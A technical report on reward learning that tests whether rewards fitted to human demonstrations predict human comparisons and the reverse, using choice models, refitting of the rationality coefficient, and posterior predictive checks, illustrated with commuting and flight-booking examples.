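# Testing whether rewards learned from demonstrations and from comparisons predict each other

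## What are demonstrations and comparisons evidence of?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that uses data about a person to estimate what that person wants. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that scores each state, action or outcome by how good it is. Researchers use reward learning where nobody can write a good rule by hand, and they rely mostly on two kinds of data. A demonstration is a record of a person doing the task. A comparison is a person's judgement of which of two behaviours or outcomes is better. If both reflect the same wants, a reward fitted to one should predict the other, which can be tested. Economists have worked on a closely related problem since about 1990, calling the two kinds of data revealed preference (choices people actually made) and stated preference (choices in hypothetical surveys).

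### Reward, return and policy

At each junction on her way to work, a driver is in some state (where she is and what the traffic is like) and takes an action, such as a left turn. The full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is its return. Suppose her reward is −1 for every minute on the road and −2 for every euro of toll. A 20-minute motorway route with a €4 toll has a return of −28, and a free 30-minute back road has a return of −30, so the motorway is slightly better for her. Many papers also discount later rewards a little, but this hardly matters for a drive to work. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

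In reward learning, we know the routes but not the weights, which here are −1 and −2. Inferring the weights from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied it to the route preferences of over 25 taxi drivers across more than 100,000 miles. They then used the trained model to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a half-finished trip.

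### Choice models

Inferring a reward from a driver's route requires an assumption about how a person with that reward would drive. If the driver never made mistakes, one trip on the motorway would rule out every reward under which €4 matters more than ten minutes. Real drivers miss exits and misjudge traffic, so the assumption must allow for error. The choice model is the assumed relationship between a reward and the probability of each choice.

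For demonstrations the usual one goes back to 2007 and Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It works action by action. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The probability that a person with reward R takes action a is then

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b available in that state. This is the Boltzmann model, and Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still call it standard. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. At a junction where the driver can take the motorway (−28), the back road (−30) or a crawl through the centre (−34), β = 1 gives probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12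 and 0.002. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that her policy does not change over time, so the probability of a whole set of demonstrations is the product of such terms, one for each recorded action.

A comparison has only two options, and the same exponential form applies to their returns:

P(route 1 preferred to route 2 | R) = exp(β R₁) / (exp(β R₁) + exp(β R₂)).

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It remains the most common model of human feedback in reward learning, according to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026). Asked which route is better, the driver picks the motorway with probability 0.88 at β = 1 and 0.73 at β = 0.5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) omits β from the formula. This doesn't restrict the model, because the probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward,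 so doubling every weight and halving β leaves them unchanged.

Both formulas make the strong assumption that the frequency of mistakes depends only on the gap in value, so near ties produce many errors and large gaps almost none. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person would need perfect knowledge of every action's value to err in exactly the Boltzmann proportions. The comparison model, in its usual form, scores a clip of behaviour by summing its rewards, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that such comparisons can fail to determine the reward. Adding the same bonus to every step, for instance, doesn't change the answers about equally long clips. Yet in a task that ends when a goal is reached, a large enough bonus makes delaying the goal the best policy. A demonstration of someone heading straight for the goal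 would be evidence against that reward, which no number of these comparisons could provide.

### Reward-rational choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that the two models are special cases of one general model. It has three parts: a set of options the person chooses from, a mapping from each option to a trajectory (or a distribution over trajectories), and β. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of β times the return of the corresponding trajectory.

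For a comparison, the set of options contains the two trajectories shown, and for a demonstration it contains every trajectory the person could have produced. These options are already trajectories, so the mapping is trivial. The mapping matters for other kinds of feedback, such as switching a robot off. There the options are "off" and "do nothing", and "off" maps to the robot's path so far followed by standing still.

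Jeon and colleagues model the demonstrator as choosing among whole trajectories, while Ramachandran and Amir model the demonstrator as choosing among single actions. In the trajectory model, the probability of taking a turn is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes that follow it, so having many decent routes makes the turn more likely. The action model counts only the best continuation. Jeon and colleagues mention the action model as a variant.

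Their example of a robot crossing a room with a rug shows how much the set of options matters. The reward has three weights, for staying off the rug, for not dirtying it, and for reaching a goal. A comparison between a path over the rug and a path around it, both ending at the goal, eliminates the rewards under which walking on the rug is good, but it doesn't constrain the goal's weight. One demonstration of the path around the rug also eliminates the rewards under which the goal is bad, because the person chose that path over all the ones that never reach the goal. Accordingly, in their simulations on small grid worlds, it was better to ask for demonstrations early on and comparisons later, for fine-tuning.

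As Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, this extra information depends on the analyst's assumptions about which options the person was choosing from, since nobody observes them. If the driver has never heard of the back road, she did not turn it down, and an analyst who includes it among her options will mistake her habit for indifference to tolls. This mistake is less likely with a comparison because she is shown both options.

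Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by supposing that a person settles for an expected reward that falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many distributions over the options meet this condition. The one with the greatest entropy, which assumes the least beyond the condition itself, is the Boltzmann distribution, and its β falls as ε rises. This derivation is a good reason to use the formula when nothing else is known about a person's mistakes, but it is not evidence that people's mistakes follow the formula.

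### Likelihood, posterior and their product

A choice model lets data count for or against a reward. The likelihood of a reward is the probability that the choice model gives to the observed data if that reward is the person's. Bayes' theorem multiplies the likelihood by a prior, the plausibility of each reward before any data, and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, a distribution over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir wanted a distribution because one stretch of behaviour usually fits several rewards. In their example, an agent keeps returning to one state, from which it moves at random to others. It may value that state or any of the states it leads to.

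A posterior can strongly favour one reward after only a few demonstrations. Suppose the driver's toll weight is either −2, as used so far, or −3, which lowers the motorway's return to −32 and gives the back road the higher return. She takes the motorway on eight of ten mornings. With β = 1, and treating each morning as one choice between the two routes, these trips favour the first reward by about 160,000 to 1. With β = 0.5, the ratio is only about 400 to 1. Much of the posterior's confidence therefore comes from the choice of β, which is an assumption about how careful she is.

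To use both sources, the standard move is to multiply:

P(R | demonstrations, comparisons) ∝ P(R) × P(demonstrations | R) × P(comparisons | R).

Jeon and colleagues give the general version, with a separate β for each piece of feedback. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) builds a learning system on it that also uses ratings and emergency stops. Every factor contains the same R, so the product is valid only if a single reward underlies both the driving and the answers, the two kinds of data are independent given that reward, and both choice models are correct.

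Baur and colleagues tested part of the last condition. In two grid worlds, they made one kind of simulated feedback noisier than the model assumed. When comparisons were the noisy source, the system that combined all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90% of its performance. When demonstrations were, it kept only 38% in one world and 50% in the other. A wrong β alone can therefore reduce performance substantially when it belongs to an influential source. They did not test the condition of a shared reward, because the simulator generated all the feedback from a single true reward. They leave real human feedback, with its biases and inconsistencies, to future work.

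### Toast and cake

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives an example in which the two sources conflict. Alice says she wants avocado toast, which is healthy, but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from her words may confidently infer that she prefers toast, and a method that learns from her actions may infer just as confidently that she prefers cake, so at least one of them is wrong. Alice may have praised toast to impress her friends, which would make the first inference wrong. Or she may want to eat better but give in to cake in moments of weakness, which would make the second wrong. In the paper, a method that interprets natural language learns from her statement, but asking her which of the two meals is better would turn the statement into a comparison.

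Suppose Alice eats cake on 18 days out of 20 but picks toast in 18 comparisons out of 20, with β = 1 throughout. Her meals fit best if cake is worth 2.2 more than toast, and her answers fit best if it is worth 2.2 less. The product of the two likelihoods peaks at a difference of zero. The combined posterior is also less than half as wide as the one from either source alone, so it puts nearly all the probability on Alice being close to indifferent. But an indifferent person would have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of eating cake on 18 or more days out of 20. More generally, Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that when the rewards conflict, every candidate reward has a very low likelihood under at least one source, and that rescaling such a posterior probably yields garbage.

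Two sources can also yield rewards that value the same things but trade them off differently. In another of their examples, an assistant books a flight for Alice and can choose one that costs \$1 and takes nine hours, \$2 and five hours, \$6 and two hours, or \$9 and one hour. She says she wants the shortest flight, but her past bookings were mostly cheap ones. Money and time count against a flight under both rewards, but the exchange rates differ so much that one reward selects the \$9 flight and the other the \$1 flight. If she actually weighs a dollar and an hour equally, the best choice is the \$2 flight, which neither reward selects.

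### Three questions about a learned reward

Testing each reward on new data from its own source can miss a conflict between the two. A reward learned from Alice's meals last month may predict her meals this month very well, and a reward learned from her answers to comparisons may predict her later answers just as well, even though the two rewards conflict.

It is much harder to tell whether the learned reward is the right one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that different rewards can produce the same behaviour, or the same preferences, so even unlimited data of that kind cannot separate them. For example, a driver who never comes near a toll road drives the same way however much she minds paying tolls. It is also not always clear what "right" means. Kaufmann and colleagues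 list as a weakness of demonstrations that people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act, so a reward that perfectly explains how someone drives might still be a poor guide for a car that drives them. In Alice's case, Krasheninnikov and colleagues decline to say what the true reward is.

The rest of this report is about a question between these two, whether a reward learned from one source predicts the other. Alice's two rewards immediately fail this test. Passing it would not prove a reward right, since the same wish to impress her friends could shape both what she orders in company and what she answers. But this question is more practical than asking for the true reward, because the meals and the answers are both on record and we can score predictions of either.

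## How does a reward learned from one source predict the other?

In cross-source prediction, an analyst fits a reward to only one source and uses it to predict the other. The analyst can start with either source, but predicting demonstrations takes a much more complex method than predicting comparisons.

### From comparisons to demonstrations

The analyst first fits a reward to the comparisons. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) treats the reward as a hidden quantity that explains a person's answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between two options gives the probability that the person prefers one to the other, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. The fitting procedure adjusts the reward to make the person's actual answers as probable as possible under this model.

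The next step is to work out how someone with this reward would behave. The reward gives the value of a single step, but a driver at a junction also cares about what comes afterwards. The usual tool is the soft-optimal policy, which two equations define:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + expected V(next state)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over the actions b available in s. The probability of action a is then exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). In a task that ends, a program can start at the destination, where V is zero, and work backwards.

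Unlike the value in Ramachandran and Amir's model, V is a softened maximum, in which every continuation counts and better ones count more. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the policy is equivalent to the trajectory model of Jeon and colleagues. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prefer the step-by-step version because a person cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance when the environment includes chance events.

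Finally, the analyst computes the score by taking the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gave each recorded action and adding the results. For example, three turns with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give a score of about −1.02.

These predictions require a planner (a program that solves the two equations) and a model of the environment (a list of the states, the actions and where each action leads). Errors in either can look like errors in the reward. For example, if the map leaves out the back road, no reward can predict the mornings when the driver took it.

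With language models the planning problem takes a different form. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the likelihoods of demonstrations and comparisons side by side, with the prompt as the state and a whole response as the action. In the notation used so far, the probability of demonstrating response y to prompt x is

π₀(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Σ π₀(z | x) exp(β r(x, z)),

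where π₀ is a default policy, usually an existing language model, and the sum runs over every possible response z. As they point out, an exact calculation requires the full menu of actions. Nobody can list every possible response, so developers train a language model on the reward by reinforcement learning and treat the result as an approximation to this policy. If it predicts the demonstrations badly, the training may be at fault and not the reward.

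### From demonstrations to comparisons

In the other direction, only fitting requires the planner. To find the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, a program has to solve the planning problem for each candidate reward it tries. To predict a comparison from the fitted reward, it sums the rewards along each option, multiplies the difference by β, and applies the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Both trajectories are already on record, so the prediction doesn't depend on what else the person could have done or where other actions would have led. At β = 1 the driver's motorway again gets a probability of 0.88 against the back road, so the score is −0.13 if she prefers the motorway and −2.13 if she doesn't.

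Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, ran this kind of test with language models. Their method alternates between improving a model under the current reward and changing the reward so that the demonstrations score higher than the model's own responses. They then tested the final reward, which was learned without any comparisons, on held-out human preferences and a public benchmark. They measured accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it treats predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 alike and does not change with β. It therefore cannot measure how noisy the answers are, which makes log-likelihood the better score here.

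The simple arithmetic depends on people judging a clip by its summed reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that they judge it by its regret instead, which is how far the decisions in it fall short of the best ones. With certain outcomes, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − (return of the clip + V*(end)),

where V* is the value of a state to someone who acts optimally from there. Suppose every step costs 1, and two clips of two steps each show one person walking towards the goal and another walking away from it. Both clips have a return of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split, but the regret model favours the first. Regret depends on V*, so predictions based on it need a planner after all. The two models agree if outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same state and run until the task ends. Complete trips from the same starting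 point are therefore safer material for this test than short clips.

### What to refit and what to keep

When a reward learned from one source is used to predict the other, its relative weights must stay fixed, because the test is about them. β should be refitted, because the same person may be more reliable in one source than in the other. For example, saying which of two routes is better is often easier than driving well.

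This refitting is unavoidable because the scale of the weights depends on β. If an analyst sets β = 1 while fitting comparisons, the size of the weights will partly reflect how reliably the person answered. Using those weights unchanged on demonstrations assumes that she drives exactly as reliably as she answers. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) avoids this assumption by limiting the length of the weight vector to 1 and giving demonstrations their own rationality coefficient. For a cross-source test, the analyst can keep the weights fixed and estimate the target source's coefficient from a small, separate part of its data.

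Ghosal and colleagues estimate β differently, by giving people a known reward and asking them to act or answer according to it. With four such rewards and five pieces of feedback on each, the fitted β worked about as well in simulation as the true one. This method uses no data from the target source, although people may pursue an assigned goal more or less carefully than their own. They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, because the learner then treats mistakes as deliberate choices. Overestimating β can also hurt prediction scores more. In a simple choice, a β that is too low can at worst reduce the score to chance, while one that is too high can lower it without limit.

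In tasks with several steps, β also affects the planning, so the program must solve the equations again for each value of β it tries. Suppose the driver's back road (−30) and the route through the centre (−34) begin with the same turn, away from the motorway. At β = 1 she turns towards the motorway with probability 0.88. At β = 0.1 the motorway is still the most probable route, at 0.42, but she is now more likely to turn away from it, with probability 0.58, because that turn leads to two routes.

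Transport researchers have long adjusted scale in this way when they move a model of travel choices from one region to another. A volume from the National Academies Press describes how Gunn and colleagues (1985) tested this in two adjacent Dutch urban regions, one around Rotterdam and The Hague and the other around Utrecht. They compared versions ranging from no adjustment to complete re-estimation, and the results favoured a few scale factors, each applied to a group of variables such as personal characteristics. Using several factors is sensible for forecasting, but it could make a test of agreement between sources too lenient. Separate factors for fares and travel times would let the trade-off between money and time change, which is exactly where the two sources might differ.

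Fitting even a single β can hide errors in the learned reward if the test is narrow. With only one pair of options, some β will reproduce any choice frequency above one half, as long as the reward favours the option chosen more often. The target data therefore need to contain several different trade-offs.

### Four flights

The four flights from Alice's example are now labelled A to D, with fares in hundreds of dollars. Suppose a group of travellers with similar tastes has answered comparisons, and the fitted utility of a flight is −(fare + hours). The group has also made 100 bookings. Each booking is a single choice that involves no planning, so the predicted share of each flight is proportional to exp(β × utility).

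| Flight | Fare | Hours | Utility | Predicted at β = 1 | Predicted at β = 0.5 | Booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | −10 | 3.4 | 10.9 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 5 | −7 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 49 |
| C | 6 | 2 | −8 | 25.1 | 29.5 | 29 |
| D | 9 | 1 | −10 | 3.4 | 10.9 | 11 |

A model that gives each flight a probability of one quarter has a log-likelihood of 100 × log(1/4), or −138.6. With β = 1, the value from the comparisons, the reward scores −133.4, which is poor for a reward that ranks the flights correctly. The score is low because the reward predicts about 7 bookings of A and D combined when there were 22, and each of those 22 lowers the log-likelihood by 3.4.

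With β = 0.5 the score rises to −119.4. No model could score noticeably better, because one whose predicted shares equal the observed frequencies also scores −119.4. The travellers book less consistently than they answer, but they trade money against time in the same way, so the same reward with more noise is enough to explain their bookings.

Choosing β on the same 100 bookings is slightly unfair, but it matters little here. Suppose another 20 travellers from the group booked A twice, B 10 times, C 6 times and D twice. Fitting β to these bookings gives about 0.54, which scores −119.5 on the original 100. A sample of 20 could easily give a worse estimate, but any β between 0.3 and 0.7 would still score −122.3 or better.

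A reward learned from the bookings also predicts the comparisons. With β set to 1, fitting to the bookings gives weights close to −0.5 on both fare and hours. This reward predicts that travellers will prefer B to C in 62% of comparisons. The reward fitted to the comparisons predicts 73%, and doubling β raises the 62% to match. A and D have equal utilities, so the predicted split between them is even for any β. If most of the travellers had booked A, no value of β could have explained it.

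### Reference scores

A log-likelihood means little without a baseline. The lowest useful baseline is chance, which gives every option the same probability and scores −0.69 per comparison. For language models, the default policy π₀ is a better baseline, since it may predict demonstrations quite well without any learned reward.

A natural upper reference is a model with the same features and choice model, fitted to other data from the target source. The difference between its score and the cross-source score measures how much predictive performance is lost by learning from the other source. Transport researchers often report this as the transfer index, which is the transferred model's improvement over a simple baseline divided by the locally fitted model's improvement over the same baseline. In the flight example, with chance as the baseline and the best possible fit in place of the local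 model, the comparison-based reward achieves 27% of the available improvement at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 0.5. A model fitted to other bookings would usually score a little lower than the best possible fit, which is fitted to the same bookings it predicts.

A pooled model with one set of weights for both sources and a separate β for each is also useful. Zeng, Viano and colleagues compare a pooled reward with one learned only from comparisons on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences. The pooled reward was 72.63% accurate and the comparison-only reward 71.15%. Nearly all the improvement came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.22% to 76.75%, while the other categories changed by about a point or less. The demonstrations evidently contained information that the comparisons lacked. But this is weak evidence about agreement between human sources,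 since GPT-4 supplied the preference labels and another language model generated the demonstrations.

A reward's fit to its own source cannot replace any of these references. Transport forecasters face the same problem with models that have to work in a later year. According to *Temporal transferability of models of mode-destination choice*, a model whose parameters do not carry over will forecast badly, however well it fitted the original data.

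A single mistaken answer can dominate the log-likelihood. If two trajectories differ in return by 20 and β is 1, choosing the wrong one lowers the log-likelihood by about 20. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* assumes that raters have a constant probability of error that does not vanish as the gap in return grows. If 2% of answers are random, a mistake lowers the log-likelihood by at most about 4.6. The assumed error rate should be the same for all the models being compared.

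### Splitting the data

Holding out a random portion of the records can make the two sources appear to conflict. The turns in one trip are closely related, as are one person's answers to similar questions. If some of them go into the training data and others into the test data, the model for the target source will have been trained on near-copies of what it must predict. The cross-source model will not, so the gap in performance between the two models grows even if the sources agree perfectly.

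The solution is to keep all the data from one person, and from one task, on the same side of the split. For a reward that describes a group, this means fitting one model to the training group's comparisons and another to the same people's demonstrations, then scoring both on demonstrations from people outside that group. The data used to estimate β should also come from people outside the test group. For a reward that describes one person, both sources must come from that person, because otherwise a difference between two people could be mistaken for a difference between what people do and what they say. The split then has to go by task, for example with her commute for training and her weekend trips for testing.

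*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) splits its demonstrations by prompt, so no prompt appears in both training and test data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and holds out whole environments, 10 of 50 layouts.

### Differences that do not matter in one source

Some changes to a reward do not affect one source but greatly affect the other. If such a change does not affect the fit to the data, the fitted reward contains an arbitrary choice, and the prediction may depend on that choice.

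The simplest case is a constant bonus, which comparisons of equally long clips cannot detect. Adding 0.5 to the driver's reward for every minute raises the motorway's return from −28 to −18 and the back road's from −30 to −15, so the back road becomes the better route. Because clips of equal length don't determine how much each minute should add or subtract, a reward fitted to them cannot predict a choice between a short route and a long one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports catastrophically poor results from the summed-reward model in tasks of variable length, with both real and simulated answers, unless the designer corrects for this. Comparisons between complete trips of different lengths would determine the per-minute amount.

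Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that gives each state a number and is zero at the end of the task. If γ = 1 and Φ is 10 on the motorway and 0 elsewhere, the driver gains 10 when she joins the motorway and loses 10 when she leaves it. This doesn't change the return of any complete trip or the best route. But it adds 10 to the return of a clip that stops halfway along the motorway.

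Skalse and colleagues proved that no number of demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal person can reveal shaping of this kind. Noisy comparisons of arbitrary fragments can reveal it, but comparisons of complete trajectories cannot if Φ is the same in every starting state. A flexible reward fitted to demonstrations, such as a neural network, may therefore predict comparisons of short clips badly even if it explains the driving correctly. Comparing complete trips avoids this problem, as does using a reward with weights only on minutes and tolls, which cannot express such a bonus.

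The same paper shows that comparisons answered without error reveal only an ordering. Someone who always prefers B to C and C to A must value an hour at between \$71 and \$133, but her answers on these flights cannot narrow that range further. Occasional mistakes would narrow it, provided their frequency follows the Boltzmann model.

Comparing the two fitted rewards weight by weight can mislead, because rewards that differ in scale or shaping can have very different weights and still predict the same driving. Overlapping features cause the same problem. If every road takes one minute per kilometre, a reward of −1 per minute and a reward of −1 per kilometre look unrelated but always agree. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a family of distances called STARC metrics, which ignore scale and shaping. These are a clear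 improvement on comparing raw weights. However, a prediction score shows whether the difference between two rewards would be visible in a particular person's choices, given how noisy those choices are, and a distance between the rewards does not.

### When the fitting data are silent

Even when both sources come from the same reward, a prediction can also fail because the fitting data contain no information about something that matters in the target data. Suppose the driver's comparisons involve only toll-free roads. They may determine the weight on travel time precisely, but they contain no information about tolls, so a fitting procedure that penalizes large weights will set the toll weight to zero. If the motorway toll then rises to €6, the motorway has a return of −32 under her true weights and the back road −30, so she usually takes the back road. The fitted reward gives −20 and −30,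 so it predicts the motorway. Refitting β doesn't help, because it goes to zero, where the prediction is no better than chance.

Larian and colleagues prove that some directions in the space of reward weights can remain undetermined however much feedback a person gives in one environment, because no two trajectories possible there differ along those directions. In one of their simulated worlds, touching lava had a weight of −8, by far the largest in magnitude, but randomly chosen pairs of trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Many comparisons were therefore of little use. With the same number of queries, a method that first selected informative environments and then informative feedback within them came close to optimal behaviour in the held-out layouts, while uniform sampling did noticeably worse. All the simulated feedback came from one true reward, so a conflict between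 sources cannot explain the difference.

Demonstrations and comparisons can also contrast different kinds of responses. Wiliński and colleagues learned a reward by training a classifier to distinguish demonstrations written by GPT-5.1, for adults or for children, from a weaker model's responses. On new prompts, a randomly chosen demonstration scored higher than a randomly chosen model response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. They then used the reward to pick the best of 16 responses from the weaker model. An AI judge preferred the pick to another randomly chosen candidate in only 54% of decided cases for adults and 63% for children. They observe that distinguishing a demonstration from a model's response is a different task from ranking one model's responses, which were often similar. A weak result on comparisons between similar responses is therefore not evidence that the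 demonstrations favor the opposite choices.

One precaution is to average the predictions over the whole posterior instead of using the single best reward. If the comparisons contain nothing about tolls, the posterior will include many toll weights, and the average prediction for a toll road will usually be less confident, by an amount that depends on the prior.

The pooled model, fitted to both the driver's answers and her driving, provides a more direct check. It learns the toll weight from her driving and still predicts her answers about toll-free roads as well as before. If her answers had implied a different toll weight from her driving, the pooled model would have predicted at least one of the two sources worse than a model fitted to that source alone.

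## What does a posterior predictive check show that a score does not?

A log-likelihood reduces a data set to one number, so different data sets can get the same score. Suppose a second group of travellers answers the comparisons just as the first group did, but books flight A 22 times, B 49, C 29 and D never. The first group booked A and D 11 times each. The fitted reward gives A and D equal utility, so at every β the likelihood is the same whichever of the two a traveller picks. The second group's bookings therefore score −119.4 at β = 0.5, the same as the first group's, even though nobody in the second group paid for D, the fastest flight.

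When everyone chooses from the same menu, the log-likelihood is β times the total utility of the chosen flights, minus a term that is the same for all data sets of that size. For a given β, the score therefore depends only on the average utility of the choices. An upper reference would reveal a problem here, because a model whose predicted shares equal the observed frequencies scores −104.2 on the second group. But the difference of 15 doesn't show what is wrong. This reference also can't be computed for drivers, who have thousands of possible routes, too many to estimate a separate share for each.

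In a posterior predictive check, the analyst simulates data from the fitted model and checks whether the real data look unusual beside them in some chosen respect.

### Where the method comes from

The statistician George Box set out the basic idea in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). Before any data arrive, a prior p(θ) and a likelihood p(y | θ) together imply a probability for every possible data set y:

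p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ,

where θ is the unknown quantity (here, the reward). If the real data are among the least probable, the model is in doubt. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, gives an example with ten trials and a prior that centres the success rate on 0.2. Three successes are unremarkable, since outcomes no more probable than this one have a total probability of 0.42. For eight successes the figure is 0.0013.

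Bayes' theorem still yields a posterior after eight successes, and the calculation gives no sign that this posterior resembles neither the prior nor the data. Alice's toast and cake had the same problem, with a combined posterior that put high probability on her being nearly indifferent. Comparing candidate models with each other doesn't solve it. In another of Box's examples, three models have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the third looks almost certain. If a fourth model that nobody considered is a thousand times more probable than those three together, including it lowers the third model's probability to about 0.001.

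Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, simulated from the posterior instead of the prior. According to Blei (2011), in *Posterior Predictive Checks*, Rubin asked what repetitions of the same study would produce, given what we have learned about θ from the data. The analyst has to choose a statistic that captures the relevant resemblance and define what counts as a repetition. For a driver, a repetition could be the same person on another morning or a new person from the same city, and the second usually allows more variation.

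Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, made this a general method and showed how much it can differ from Box's. They take 100 observations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which under the prior can be anywhere between −100,000 and 100,000. The observations average 5.1 and the largest is 8.1. In simulations from the posterior, the largest value reaches 8.1 about 15% of the time, so it is not surprising. In simulations from the prior, the largest values spread out towards 100,000, so 8.1 looks far too small.

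### The cross-source version

To check a reward learned from comparisons against bookings or trips, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a reward from the posterior given the comparisons, and draw a β for the demonstrations from a posterior based on a separate part of them.
2. Compute the choice probabilities that this reward and β imply. For driving, this step needs the planner.
3. Simulate a data set of the same size as the real one, with the same menus or the same starting points and destinations.
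4. Compute the chosen statistic T on the simulated data.
5. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times and see where the real value of T falls among the simulated ones.

The check can also run in the other direction, using the posterior from the comparisons to predict the bookings. That posterior serves as Box's prior because the bookings being tested did not influence it.

The p-value is the share of simulated data sets in which T is at least as large as in the real data. Values near 0 or 1 are suspicious, so a two-sided check doubles the smaller tail probability. T may also depend on the reward, as the regret of a trip does. When it does, Gelman and colleagues compute T on the real and the simulated data for each posterior draw of the reward and count how often the simulated value is larger. The p-value is the probability of data at least this extreme if the two sources share a reward and the choice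 models are correct, not the probability that they share a reward.

### The second group of travellers

A natural statistic for the second group is the number of bookings of A minus the number of bookings of D, which is 22. At β = 0.5, the model gives each of these flights a probability of 0.109. The simulated difference averages 0, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.217), or about 4.7, so the real value is 4.7 standard deviations away. More noise doesn't explain this gap either, because the standard deviation is only 7.1 even at β = 0.

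This calculation treats the fitted reward as exact, but a posterior from real comparisons always leaves some uncertainty. The fitted reward values an hour at \$100. If an hour were worth \$90, A would lead D by 4.5 bookings on average, and if it were worth \$110, D would lead A by 4.2. The table shows what happens when the posterior for the value of an hour is a normal distribution centred on \$100, with β still at 0.5.

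| Posterior standard deviation of an hour's value | Standard deviation of A minus D in simulations | Simulations in which A leads by 22 or more |
|---|---|---|
| \$0 | 4.7 | about 3 in a million |
| \$10 | 6.4 | 0.09% |
| \$20 | 10.0 | 3% |
| \$40 | 18.5 | 15% |

So the same bookings are overwhelming evidence of a conflict if the comparisons determine the trade-off precisely, but hardly any evidence if they leave it uncertain.

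### Why the checked data should be new

An ordinary posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, explain that this makes the check conservative, meaning that it flags problems too rarely. Even in very large samples, its p-values are not spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the model is correct, as valid p-values would be.

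For example, if an analyst fits the weights to the second group's own bookings, the best fit gives a value of about \$70 for an hour and a predicted lead of about 15 for A over D. The real lead of 22 is only 1.5 standard deviations from that prediction. The average fare is an even worse statistic for this purpose, because the fitting procedure makes the predicted average equal the real one, \$294, so the fitted weights always pass the check. The reward learned from the comparisons predicts an average of \$383 with a standard deviation of \$26, so it clearly fails the same check.

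Gelman and colleagues accept some leniency in their check. They describe a linear model with 200 parameters and 250 data points whose misfit is three standard deviations above what a classical test expects, but only one above the average in their check. They argue that such a misfit may not harm the practical conclusions. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to decide whether a model is good enough to use, but it doesn't help much in testing whether two sources agree, because a model with that much freedom can fit both even when they disagree.

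*Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) solves the problem by comparing the simulations with new data. A cross-source check does the same, using an entire source as the new data. If a single reward produced both the answers and the bookings, and the prior and choice models are correct, the real bookings are one more draw from the distribution that generated the simulated ones. A 5% threshold then produces false alarms 5% of the time. This argument fails if the analyst also tunes β on the bookings under test, but that matters little for A minus D because β doesn't change the expected difference.

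Dependence between observations also makes checking harder. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* that a suitable held-out set is hard to construct when observations are strongly dependent, as in seismic recordings. A second source helps because answers to comparisons are not near-copies of trips, but the simulation must still reproduce the dependence within the target source. If two frugal travellers made all 22 bookings of A, the data contain far fewer than 100 independent choices, and a standard deviation of 4.7 is much too small.

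### Choosing statistics

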